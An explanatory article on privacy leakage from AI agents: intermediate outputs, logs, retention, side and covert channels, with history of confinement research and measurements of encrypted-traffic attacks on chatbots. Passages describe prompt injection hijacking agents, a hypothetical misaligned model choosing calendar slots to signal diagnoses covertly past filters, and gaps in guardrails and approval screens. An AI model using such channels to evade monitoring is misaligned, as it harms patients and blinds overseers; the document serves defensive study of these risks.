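# How information leaks from AI systems through intermediate and short-lived outputs

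## What an AI system emits besides its final answer

An AI agent is a language model connected to other programs and run in a loop. The model reads a request, chooses an action such as searching a database or sending an email, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes the task. Along the way it produces much that its user never sees, such as working notes, search queries, messages to other programs, and entries in memory and logs. The full record of a run, including its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and messages, is called its trajectory. Private information can leak at any point in the trajectory, and also through things that hardly count as output, such as the size and timing of the network packets that carry an answer.

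When language models only answered questions, a developer could protect private data at a single point, by checking the answer before it reached the user. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy research on agents, argues that agents no longer have such a single checkpoint. An agent passes sensitive values through queries and notes before it answers, keeps memory between sessions, and often has wider permissions than its task requires.

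*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for privacy in multi-agent systems, describes an audit of healthcare workflows. In one, a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record. A review of only the final output would have missed the leak.

### One booking, step by step

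Suppose a clinic runs a similar assistant, and a patient with heart failure asks it for a follow-up appointment, in the morning if possible.

Before it replies, the model writes working notes, known as a reasoning trace, a scratchpad or a chain of thought. The model has been given the patient's record, so her diagnosis may well appear in the notes, even though it isn't needed to find a free morning. Who can read the notes depends on who runs the model. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide to this feature of the company's Claude models, customers never receive the raw trace. A separate model writes a summary, which recent models show only if the customer asks for it. Customers also receive an encrypted copy of the trace, which their software must return unchanged on the next turn. *Reasoning models*, from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes a similar arrangement, with a summary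 on request. OpenAI does report how many reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) each response used. A clinic that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has the whole trace.

Next the model makes a tool call, a structured request to an outside program. The call contains the tool's name and its arguments, the data the model fills in. A booking tool needs a name, a doctor and a time, but if it also has a free-text field for notes, the model can put the diagnosis there. *ToolMinimize* (2026), a paper on auditing and rewriting such calls, ranks this over-sharing as the most pervasive privacy threat at the boundary between agents and tools. Even without a break-in, the tool's operator may keep and analyse what arrives, a corporate proxy that decrypts traffic may read it in transit, and a company that sees calls to several tools may combine them into a profile that no single call contains.

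The assistant then asks a second agent to check the patient's insurance. Forwarding the whole conversation is convenient, and *ToolMinimize* describes this as typical even when the subtask needs only a small part of it. The patient sees none of this exchange. After the booking, the assistant saves a memory entry for next time ("prefers mornings, heart failure"). Lahjouji and Colaco note that such entries can resurface for a different user, and that no control in their survey yet meets the obligation to delete or revoke what an agent has stored.

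Monitoring software also writes logs while the system runs, and their contents depend on default settings. According to Sentry's *Data Privacy* page, its monitoring tools collect prompts, responses, tool-call arguments and tool results unless the developer turns this off. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open standard for the same kind of record, leaves out the message history unless the developer turns it on. Two clinics with identical assistants could therefore store very different amounts of patient data if neither checked this setting.

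The confirmation comes last. By default, OpenAI generates a complete response before sending it, but a developer can choose to stream the response to the user in pieces as the model generates it. Tool-call arguments can also be streamed. OpenAI warns that partial text is harder to moderate, and any moderation scores the developer requests arrive only after the full output is complete. The patient may therefore read a sentence before its moderation scores arrive. Anyone on the network path can also record the sizes and times of the encrypted packets that carry each piece.

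The provider may also hold a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to reprocess text. The table shows all of these outputs for the one booking.

| Output | Who can see it | How long it lasts | Would a filter on the final answer read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streamed confirmation | The patient, piece by piece | On screen at once; OpenAI by default stores responses made through its main developer interface for 30 days | Yes, though perhaps after the patient has |
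| Reasoning trace | The model's provider; the clinic's developers get a summary or nothing | OpenAI drops it from the model's context between turns; Anthropic returns an encrypted copy | No |
| Tool-call arguments | The tool's operator and any proxy that decrypts the traffic | As long as the operator chooses | No |
| Message to the second agent | That agent and whoever runs it | As long as its context or logs last | No |
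| Memory entry | Later sessions, possibly another patient's | Until someone deletes it | No |
| Log line | The clinic's engineers, the monitoring vendor, the model's provider | Up to 30 days in OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, barring legal or safety exceptions; elsewhere as the operator decides | No |
| Key-value cache | The provider's own machines | At most 24 hours at OpenAI | No |
| Packet sizes and times | Anyone on the network path | Gone at once unless someone records them | No |

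The last column reflects where developers attach their checks. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for people building agents, describes input checks that run only on the first agent in the chain and output checks that run only on the agent that produces the final output. A check on tool calls covers only the function tool a developer attaches it to. According to OpenAI's documentation, these tool checks do not cover handing a task to another agent, or built-in tools such as the one that runs shell commands. A developer who wants the insurance message read has to set that up separately.

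### Private facts that get out, and actions that nobody checked

Leakage usually means that an outsider learns something private. Oversight can also fail in a different way, when an agent's output takes effect before anyone responsible for the system has examined it. People easily confuse the two because the same unguarded tool call often causes both.

Leaking a secret and escaping oversight are separate failures, and either can happen without the other. If a receptionist reads and approves an email that tells a patient's employer her diagnosis, the secret leaks even though someone checked the output. If the assistant cancels the wrong appointment through an unchecked tool call, the action escapes oversight, but no outsider learns anything. If it emails the patient's record to a wrong address without a check, both failures happen at once. The remedies also differ. In this last case, data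 minimisation, the rule that a component should receive only the data its task needs, would have kept the diagnosis out of the email, whereas a pause for approval would have held back the whole email.

Pausing for approval helps only if the reviewer can see what the system is about to do. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an approval screen that shows only "Schedule follow-up emails" and hides five tool calls, including a query to a customer database of 50,000 records. The paper's catalogue of threats was compiled with the help of generative AI, so this is a plausible scenario rather than a recorded incident. With OpenAI's default settings, an action can also begin before an input check finishes, because the check runs alongside the model and its tool calls to save time.

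Researchers also disagree about when a private fact counts as leaked, which affects every leakage rate they publish. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates what a system uses from what an attacker can recover. For attack attempt j, U_j is the set of private items the system selects and works with, and V_j is the set that can be recovered from the output the attacker sees. Total leakage over n attempts is the number of distinct items across V_1, V_2, …, V_n. If the booking assistant draws on twelve fields of the record and an attacker can reconstruct two of them, twelve fields are exposed inside the system and two have leaked.

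El Yagoubi and colleagues set a stricter standard. They list the fields a task requires and count a leak whenever any other private field appears in a channel. A field counts as appearing if its similarity score is above a set threshold. An unneeded diagnosis passed between two agents in the same clinic is therefore a leak, even if no outsider reads it. They argue that systems log and store internal messages, where an intruder may later find them, and that privacy law in several jurisdictions limits internal sharing to what is necessary. Both definitions are defensible, but a leak rate under the stricter one mostly measures unnecessary sharing, so it doesn't show how often an outsider learned something.

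### Outputs that vanish and copies that stay

An overseer who reads outputs after the fact has more context and more time, but can only read outputs that still exist. OpenAI keeps its business customers' compliance logs for 30 days, after which customers cannot recover logs they haven't downloaded. Some customers have approval for Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps their content out of the company's abuse-monitoring logs. When one of these customers runs a request in the background without explicitly asking for storage, OpenAI deletes the response after roughly ten minutes. For all customers, files in the temporary containers where agents run code are lost when the containers expire.

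Sometimes a saved record of a model's reasoning contains no readable text. The blog post *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* describes an attempt to inspect the reasoning that Anthropic's coding agent had saved to disk. The log held a 600-character signature and no text. This is one user's experience, but it matches Anthropic's documentation, according to which the signature contains the full reasoning in encrypted form and only the company's servers decrypt it.

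Copies meant to be temporary can also be kept longer than planned. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI explained that a court order in a lawsuit required it to keep consumer chats and developer content that it would ordinarily have removed within 30 days, including chats users had deleted. The obligation ended on September 26, 2025. In an update that October, OpenAI said it still held a limited set of data from April to September 2025, under legal hold and accessible only to a small legal and security team. The order did not affect customers with a zero-retention agreement, because there was nothing to preserve. A clinic with such an agreement protects its patients from having their data kept under a similar order, but it also has no provider's copy to use as evidence if its agent misbehaves.

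### Ordinary disclosure, side channels and covert channels

The diagnosis in the notes field is an ordinary disclosure because it is stated in plain words, in a channel meant for communication. A check that reads the field can find it.

A side channel is an observable by-product, such as timing or packet size, that unintentionally reveals information. An eavesdropper on a clinic's wireless network can't read encrypted messages, but their length alone may reveal whether a patient received a one-line confirmation or two pages of instructions for a colonoscopy.

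In a covert channel, a sender deliberately passes information along a path not meant for communication. The term comes from 1970s research on confining untrusted programs. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, the *covert channel* entry specifies two cooperating parties who break the system's security policy without exceeding their access rights. The *covert storage channel* entry covers the type in which one party writes to a storage location that the other later reads. The clinic's calendar could be such a location. Suppose the booking agent must not tell an outside contractor's agent anything about diagnoses, but both can see the calendar. If four morning slots suit the patient equally well, the choice among them can carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits, enough to signal which of four diagnostic groups she belongs to. A filter that searches for medical words won't catch the signal, because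 every booking looks normal and contains no such words.

The same physical quantity can be a side channel or a covert channel. A delay that happens to vary with a reply's content is a side channel, but it becomes a covert channel when a model varies it on purpose to send information to someone who knows the code.

### Careless, hijacked and misaligned models

If an auditor finds the diagnosis in the notes field, the model may have carelessly copied in whatever information it had because it had no instructions to leave anything out. Or an attacker may have hijacked the model, usually through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, a document or a tool's reply. The model then follows them as if they came from its user. Or the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and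 the disclosure serves those aims.

The log line looks the same in all three cases, but evidence about one does not automatically apply to another. El Yagoubi and colleagues define three levels of threat: no adversary, an adversary who manipulates what the agent reads, and an adversary who controls some component of the system. Lahjouji and Colaco list four ways of triggering a leak: prompt injection, poisoned memory, excessive permissions and a compromised fellow agent. Neither list includes a model with aims of its own. The detection methods reflect this omission. El Yagoubi and colleagues search for planted marker strings, extract structured fields and have a language model judge the rest, which suits a sender that makes no effort to hide. A low leak rate by that measure is weak evidence about a model that would choose the calendar over the notes field to avoid detection.

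Some evidence from prompt-injection tests also applies to misaligned models. If an injected instruction can get an agent to send a record to an outside address, a misaligned model could send one the same way, though the test doesn't show whether any model would do so unprompted. Some defences also apply to both cases. A block on unapproved outside addresses works whatever the reason for the message, but an instruction to leave out diagnoses works only if the model is willing to follow it.

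## What covert-channel research established about confined programs

In the early 1970s, computer scientists began working on how to contain a program without relying on its cooperation. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. He called the program the service and the person behind it the owner. In the booking example, the clinic is the customer, the assistant is the service, and the owner is anyone to whom the assistant might be signalling diagnoses.

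Lampson assumed that ordinary access controls already keep the service away from any data the customer hasn't handed over. If the service does its job badly, the customer can use the wrong outputs as evidence for a claim, but if it passes the customer's data to the service's owner, there will generally be no sign of it. The confinement problem is to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak data, even if confinement stops the program from working.

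### Lampson's leaks and rules

Lampson listed seven ways the data could leak. Three are straightforward: the service can keep the data in memory until its owner next calls it, write it to a permanent file in the owner's directory, or send it as a message to another program the owner controls.

The service can also leak data through a temporary file. Most programs need temporary files, so the customer can't reasonably forbid them. The service can give its owner access to one. An owner who checks often enough can copy the contents before the service finishes and the system destroys the file, so anyone who inspects the disk afterwards will find nothing.

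The bill can carry data too, because the owner must receive a copy. A charge that can be any whole number of cents from $0.00 to $10.23 has 1,024 possible values, so it can convey 10 bits. Lampson thought that a restricted format could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that removing it would take much stronger measures.

File locks are a less obvious way to leak data. A lock stops one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. Suppose the service may only read a certain file, while the owner's program may write to it. The service can send one bit by opening the file or leaving it closed, and the owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the file for writing. With three such files (one for the bit, one to signal that the bit is ready, and one to confirm receipt), the two programs can pass a stream of any length.

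Finally, the service can send a message by varying how heavily it loads the machine, for example by changing how often it fetches memory from disk. A program running at the same time can detect the resulting changes in its own speed. Other users' activity makes this channel noisy, but a suitable code gets the message through reliably as long as the effect isn't zero.

Lampson sorted these paths into storage channels, such as files and locks; legitimate channels, such as the bill; and covert channels, such as the load on the machine, which nobody intended to carry information at all. Later writers widened the term "covert" to include misused storage such as the file lock, and this is now the usual meaning.

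The safest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. This is impractical because even opening a file means calling the supervisor, the core of the operating system. Lampson therefore proposed a rule of transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. The supervisor cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it.

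Two further rules, masking and enforcement, address leaks through the customer's bill and the program's load on the machine. Masking requires the service to let the customer determine everything it puts into these channels. For the bill, the vendor publishes its pricing rules and the customer calculates the charge, as with a purchase order, but the service can refuse the job. Enforcement requires the supervisor to make the program's use of the machine match the customer's specification, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding unneeded disk accesses. Lampson warned that the overhead of enforcement could be high. A customer willing to accept some leakage could instead limit the capacity of the covert channels.

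All of this depends on a complete list of channels. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in even a moderately complex system, and he assumed only for the sake of argument that his own examples were sufficient.

An exchange two years later confirmed this doubt. In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), Lipner proposed to prevent leaks through storage by proving that the operating system never lets a borrowed program write where the security policy forbids it. One possible policy was the high-water-mark rule, which gives each new object, such as a file, the highest classification of anything its creator has read. In an informal working paper, *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), Saltzer pointed out that this rule creates another channel. If less trusted programs can see that the new objects exist, a confined program can send 10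 bits by creating between 0 and 1,023 of them, even if no one opens them.

### Searching a system for channels

The engineers of Multics, an early time-sharing system, looked for covert channels by brainstorming. *Covert Channel Analysis* (Loepere, 1984) describes a meeting of several people who knew the system's internals, where each proposed ways to misuse its mechanisms and the others criticized the proposals. The team then tested each surviving idea to see whether the channel existed and estimated how fast it could carry data.

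Richard Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, published in 1983, made the search more systematic. The analyst makes a row for every attribute that programs share and a column for every operation they can perform. An R in a cell means the operation reads the attribute or has a result that depends on it. An M means the operation modifies the attribute. Here is a small matrix for a system with files of fixed size.

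| Shared attribute | Read file | Write file | Lock file | Request disk space | Read error log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | R | M | | | |
| Lock status | R | R | R, M | | |
| Free disk space | | | | R, M | (R) |
| Error log | | | | M | R |

A row is a possible channel if the confined program can perform an operation marked M and an outsider can perform one marked R. File contents meet this test, but access controls already cover them. Lock status also meets it, which gives Lampson's file-lock channel. So does free disk space, which gives a channel Loepere calls a classic. The confined program fills the disk to send a 1 or leaves room to send a 0, and the outsider requests a block to see whether the system refuses.

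The bracketed R marks an indirect path. A refused request for space adds a line to the error log, so a program that reads the log can learn whether the disk was full without requesting space itself. Kemmerer's method keeps adding bracketed entries until no new ones appear. For a timing channel, the outsider also needs a clock, and the confined program must be able to change how long the outsider's operation takes.

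The matrix produces candidates, some of which are harmless or unusable, and it can't reveal an attribute the analyst forgot to list. It still became a standard tool. The covert-channel guide in *The Rainbow Books*, a series from the US National Computer Security Center, includes the matrix in its appendix on analysis software.

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer instead defined a property, called noninterference, that a system without such channels would have. Purdue University's lecture notes *Noninterference* explain that one group of users, G, does not interfere with another, G′, if, for every sequence of commands, the users in G′ see exactly the same outputs after the full sequence as they would after the same sequence with all of G's commands deleted.

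The disk example fails this test. If a confined program in G fills the disk, a user in G′ who requests a block is refused. The same request succeeds if the confined program's commands are deleted. Because the outputs differ, the analyst can tell that information has flowed without knowing what code the two sides had agreed on. A channel that uses delay also fails the test, but only if the model includes the timing of outputs in what users see.

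The definition assumes that the system holds nothing sensitive at the start and that secrets enter only through commands, so it is awkward to apply to a system that already stores many confidential files. It also forbids information flows that people want. A login screen must respond differently to a right and a wrong password, and a hospital may want to publish an average computed from private records. Few practical systems have met the full definition.

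### Why a slow channel can still matter

Engineers could seldom remove every channel, so they had to decide which ones to tolerate. The US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, required developers to search for covert channels if they wanted one of its higher security ratings. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) reports that class B2 required developers to look for storage channels and measure them, class B3 extended the search to timing channels, and class A1 required formal methods.

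The numbers appear in a separate chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which classes anything above 100 bits per second as high. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device could print it. Channels below 1 bit per second are "acceptable in most application environments". The system should, "wherever possible", be able to audit the use of channels that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds. Proctor and Neumann describe the limit of 1 bit per second as a requirement for B2 designs, but the chapter presents it as guidance and notes that some systems can't meet it at acceptable speed. The Multics team based its own working rules on this guidance.

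| Rate of the channel | Orange Book guideline | Multics practice in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | High; a secure system should not contain it | Remove it or slow it down |
| 10 to 100 | Audit where possible | Remove, slow or audit |
| 1 to 10 | Audit where possible | Remove, slow, audit, or document for administrators |
| 0.1 to 1 | Acceptable in most settings; audit where possible | May be ignored |
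| Below 0.1 | Acceptable in most settings | May be ignored |

Auditing works only if use of the channel looks unusual. Loepere notes that programs rarely keep asking for space on a disk they have just found full, so a run of refusals in the log is suspicious. But memory is fetched from disk constantly, so nobody could pick out from the log the fetches made to send information.

How much gets through a slow channel is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a confined program can signal only by how long it takes over a task, either 1 second or 2 seconds, and its accomplice can always tell which. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that last exactly t seconds. Every message ends in a 1-second signal or a 2-second signal, so

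N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

There is one message of 1 second and there are two of 2 seconds, so the counts run 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, the Fibonacci numbers. In 10 seconds the program can choose among 89 messages, which conveys log₂ 89 ≈ 6.5 bits. Over longer periods N(t) grows in proportion to φᵗ, where φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, use Claude Shannon's definition of the capacity of a noiseless channel, the long-run value of log₂ N(t)/t. In this case

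C = log₂ φ ≈ 0.69 bits per second.

A 256-bit encryption key therefore takes about 369 seconds to send, or just over six minutes. A simple code is nearly as fast. If 1 second stands for a 0 and 2 seconds for a 1, a key with equal numbers of each takes 384 seconds.

This channel is slow enough to count as acceptable in most settings under the Orange Book guideline, yet it can leak a key that lets an intruder decrypt everything the key protects. At a tenth of a bit per second, the rate at which auditing should begin, leaking the key takes about 43 minutes. A one-megabyte file would take more than four months even at the higher rate. A rate limit therefore protects bulk data fairly well but does little for a short secret. *A Survey and Taxonomy*, a later review of how to measure covert channels, makes a similar distinction between systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information leaks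 and systems that fail only if the leak continues at a high enough rate.

Moskowitz and Kang show that a channel with zero capacity can still be unsafe. In one of their examples, the first bit takes 1 clock tick to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The capacity is zero because the rate falls to zero in the long run, but the first four bits arrive without error in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 ticks. Another of their zero-capacity channels carries 100 bits without error in the first tick and only noise after that.

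They therefore proposed a small message criterion, to be used alongside capacity. Under it, a designer states what the system may tolerate for the length of a message in bits, the time it takes to arrive, and how accurately it arrives. The clinic might decide that no outsider should learn a patient's diagnostic group, the 2 bits in the calendar example, within a year with better accuracy than guessing. The designer has to set these limits, which depend on how much harm the secret could do. Under this criterion, a low average rate is not enough to declare a system safe.

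Proctor and Neumann went further and argued that most installations handling classified data should tolerate no covert channels at all. In one of their examples, noise cuts a channel from one bit per second to a millionth of a bit per second, and the answer to a yes-or-no question still gets out in less than twelve days. They accepted slow leaks when the secret expires first, as some battlefield information does. They also accepted most covert channels if experts have checked every program on the machine for hidden malicious code and the system has no tool that can create new, unchecked programs. A system with an AI agent that writes and runs its own code would not meet the second condition.

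### What it costs to close a timing channel

Lipner concluded in 1975 that an operating system could close storage and legitimate channels with little penalty, but that closing a covert channel based on time would bring "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". *Confinement* (Hook, 2009), a set of lecture slides that quotes this passage, traces the problem to shared resources. Computers are efficient because programs use whatever capacity others leave idle, but this sharing also lets each program detect what the others are doing.

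The most direct remedy is to stop the timing from depending on the secret. According to a recollection of an early Multics demonstration, published on the history site Multicians, this would have meant allotting processor time slots in advance and letting the processor sit idle in any slot its holder didn't need. The same remedy for outputs is fixed-rate release, in which every reply leaves on a set schedule. If 99 replies in 100 take 1 second to prepare and the last takes 10, the average wait is 1.09 seconds. To hide which reply was slow, the system must hold all of them for 10 seconds, about nine times as long. Chatbot operators face a similar tradeoff when they pad or delay encrypted traffic.

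Adding noise is less drastic, but it can hurt performance just as much. Moskowitz and Kang analysed a database in which every user must approve each update. A malicious user can veto an update to send a 1 or approve it to send a 0. The system can obscure the signal by making every user veto at random with probability p. With 15 users, including the sender and the receiver, a legitimate update then needs 1/(1 − p)¹⁵ attempts on average.

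The noise slows legitimate work about as much as it slows the leak. With p at 0.1, an honest user needs about five attempts on average, and the standard capacity formula for a channel of this type gives 0.15 bits per attempt, down from 1 bit without noise. Raising p to 0.3 cuts the capacity to about 0.005 bits per attempt, but an honest user then needs 211 attempts on average.

Fuzzy time, which Wei-Ming Hu introduced in 1991, makes the receiver's clock less accurate. A program needs a clock to read a signal in the timing of events. The core of the operating system therefore delays everything that could serve as one and blurs its timing, including timer signals, notices that a disk operation has finished, and data arriving from other devices. Programs that aren't leaking information also lose their accurate clocks and have to wait for the delayed events. A receiver can still average over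 many blurred readings, so the channel is slower but still usable.

The US Naval Research Laboratory's Pump comes closest to avoiding the loss of performance, though only for one task. A low-security system that sends messages to a high-security one needs acknowledgements to determine when to resend. But a malicious program on the high side can send information back by varying the delay of each acknowledgement. The Pump sits between the two systems, stores each message, and sends the acknowledgement itself after a random delay based on the high side's recent average. Kang and Moskowitz, in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (1993), report that it limits the capacity of the channel without lengthening the average delay. They later specified that performance doesn't suffer when the two sides respond at about the same speed, and called the device "quasi-secure". A little information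 can still get through because the average delay depends on the high side's behaviour.

Aslan Askarov, Danfeng Zhang and Andrew Myers proposed a more general method, predictive mitigation, in 2010. In a simple version, the system releases one output per second as long as the program keeps up. An observer learns nothing from this timing because it is predictable. If an output isn't ready when it is due, the observer learns something from the gap, and the system doubles the interval from then on. Because of the doubling, only about log₂ T such failures can occur in T seconds. Each can occur at no more than T different moments, so it leaks at most log₂ T bits. The total leak is therefore at most about (log₂ T)² bits.

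Over a day this comes to roughly 270 bits, compared with 60,000 for the two-signal channel. Over ten days it comes to 390, compared with 600,000. An encryption key would still fit in 270 bits, so a designer guarding a short secret would need a tighter limit. The delays also accumulate, and after ten failures the program may release only one output every 17 minutes.

Proctor and Neumann thought it was a mistake to keep repairing shared processors. They proposed giving each level of secrecy its own processor and sharing only devices such as disk drives and network connections, whose capacity a designer can divide in advance. Some of that capacity would go unused, but they accepted the loss of efficiency because the system would have no covert channels.

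## Measurements of encrypted traffic, shared caches and processors

Commercial AI services depend on the kind of sharing that Proctor and Neumann wanted to end. Many customers use the same processors and memory, and the answers travel over networks that other people can watch. Since 2024, researchers have measured how much an outsider can learn as a result. In almost all of their experiments, the model is an ordinary chatbot answering ordinary questions, and the leak comes from the systems that store and deliver its answers.

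### Why encryption leaves sizes and times visible

Chatbots normally send their answers over TLS, the encryption standard that protects most websites. TLS makes the content unreadable, but the ciphers in common use barely change its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, a study from Microsoft, give the relation as

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant.

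If a service sends each token in its own message, an eavesdropper can subtract the constant overhead to get the length of every token. If the clinic's assistant streams "You have heart failure" one word at a time, the eavesdropper gets lengths of 3, 4, 5 and 7. "She took their luggage" has the same lengths, so the eavesdropper can't identify a four-word message from lengths alone, but over a long answer, grammar and subject matter rule out most of the alternatives. Encryption doesn't hide timing either, because the service sends each token soon after the model produces it.

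Roy Weiss, Daniel Ayzenshteyn and Yisroel Mirsky demonstrated this attack in 2024 by training a language model to turn a sequence of token lengths into plausible sentences. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved agents on their computers, the attack reconstructed 27% of responses and identified the topic of 53%. A reconstruction counted as a success if it was at least 50% similar to the original, so the 27% includes many imperfect copies.

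Providers responded quickly. The network company Cloudflare added a field of random length to every streamed token in March 2024. OpenAI's developer interface, which used to put exactly two tokens in each packet, switched to a varying number. *SkillWatermark* (2026), a paper on a newer traffic attack, describes the 2024 method as ineffective under current conditions because of padding and batching. However, later attacks don't need the exact token lengths that the 2024 method relied on.

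### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise conversations on one chosen topic, which is easier than reconstructing the text. Their topic was whether money laundering is legal. They sent each of 28 commercial models 100 phrasings of the question, 100 times each, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They inserted extra spaces to make every request different, so that a provider's cache would not distort the timing. For each answer, they recorded the size of every encrypted record and the time since the previous one.

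They then trained classifiers to separate the target topic from the rest, using only these sizes and gaps. They tried a set of decision trees, a recurrent neural network, and a small language model adapted to read traffic. They trained separate classifiers for each service and held back 20 of the 100 phrasings for testing, so the classifiers had to recognise wordings that weren't in the training data.

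Such a classifier is measured by its recall, the share of target conversations that it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the target topic. An eavesdropper who lowers the threshold for flagging a conversation gets more recall but usually less precision. McDonald and Bar Or summarise this tradeoff with the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100% is perfect and guessing scores about 50%.

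The results table shows scores above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score is 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite, and three versions of Google's Gemini fall between 81% and 85%. Sizes usually revealed more than times. For Mistral Large, the recurrent network scored 100% from sizes alone and 64% from times alone. Timing was more useful for some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at once.

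In these tests almost half of the conversations were about money laundering. On a real network hardly any would be, and this changes what the scores mean. Suppose there are 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target. With recall r and a false-alarm rate f,

precision = r / (r + 10,000f).

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about ten false alarms for each target. At that rate, a classifier that caught every target would be right in only one of 11 alarms, and one that caught a fifth of the targets would be right in one of 51.

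McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this ratio. They report 100% precision at 20% recall for 17 models. When recall rose to 50%, precision stayed at 100% for eight of those models. It fell sharply for others among the 17, to 10.5% in the case of OpenAI's o1-mini.

The precision figures for 10,000 unrelated conversations per target are projections, since no one ran the classifiers at that ratio. They are consistent with a test set of about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the Quora questions. One false alarm in a set of that size is a rate of 0.043%, which at 50% recall gives a precision of 10.5%, the same as the projected figure for o1-mini. If the test set was that size, a projected precision of 100% means that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,340 conversations. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.13%, which would put precision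 at 20% recall below 2%.

Microsoft also cautioned in its announcement that the volume and diversity of the data limit the projections. The experiment is strong evidence that encrypted traffic reveals the topic, but much weaker evidence that someone could monitor a whole population with almost no false alarms. A patient eavesdropper might do better than the test, though. Accuracy kept rising as the researchers added training data, and they did not test multi-turn conversations or multiple conversations from the same person.

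### Padding, batching and injected packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. They measured padding on live traffic from Microsoft's Azure service and simulated the other two on recorded traffic. The table gives their results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly exposed and hard to protect.

| Defence | What changes | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
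| Random padding | Each piece carries extra text of random length | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
| Batching | Five tokens travel together | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Injected packets | Fake packets leave at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Batching worked better on most of the other simulated models, where sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk. But two Qwen models that already sent four or five tokens at a time were among the 17 with a projected precision of 100%. The effect of injecting packets also varied between models. When the attack used only packet sizes, its score fell from 90% to 72% on Grok 3 mini but didn't fall on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

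When targets are rare, a drop of four or five points in a classifier's score can matter a great deal. Before any provider had deployed a fix, the classifier scored 98.6% on GPT-4o mini when OpenAI served the model and 93.4% when Microsoft did. At 50% recall, its projected precision was 100% for OpenAI and 0.4% for Microsoft. This helps explain why McDonald and Bar Or think that padding on Azure probably removes the practical risk from current methods, even though the classifier still scores 92.9%.

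Providers were first notified in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Azure now add a field called "obfuscation" that contains text of random length, and Mistral adds a similar field called "p". Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied.

### What survives the defences

A provider's protections don't always reach the user. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorted AI services into seven common arrangements and found thorough protection in only one, the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google host themselves, which both batch and pad their text. Most developer interfaces batched a few tokens at a time without padding. Cloudflare's was the only one that Zhang and colleagues knew to use padding. This conflicts with Microsoft's account of what OpenAI and Azure had deployed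 by then, so the survey may understate how well developer interfaces were protected.

The problem is more lasting when a company, such as a clinic, builds a chatbot on someone else's model. The model's provider can pad and batch the text it sends to the clinic's server, but common web software then unpacks it and sends it to the patient one token at a time. An eavesdropper on the patient's side sees the same fine detail as if the provider had not padded or batched the text. The clinic would have to add its own padding, which the popular frameworks that Zhang and colleagues examined don't support.

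To measure the leak, they asked the services to diagnose patients from lists of symptoms and to classify legal clauses, with ten possible labels for each task. A classifier then predicted the label from the traffic. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Service | Medical, from lengths and grouping | Legal, from lengths and grouping | Medical, from grouping alone | Legal, from grouping alone |
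|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | 98.2% | 92.9% | 73.3% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek's developer interface | 93.7% | 88.7% | 72.6% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o's developer interface | 73.0% | 80.7% | 11.0% | 10.1% |
| A chatbot built on GPT | 92.0% | 89.2% | 11.2% | 10.5% |

"Grouping" is the number of tokens that arrive together. The last two columns show roughly how much an observer can still infer once padding hides the lengths. For the GPT services, the observer does no better than guessing. For DeepSeek, the observer can still recover more than half of the labels, because the number of tokens in each group depends on what the model is writing.

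Some methods for speeding up language models make the timing of an answer depend on its content, even when every packet is the same size. In speculative decoding, a quick process guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks all of the guesses in one step. Several tokens come out together when the text is predictable and most guesses are right, but only one or two at a time when it isn't. DeepSeek's multi-token prediction has a similar effect.

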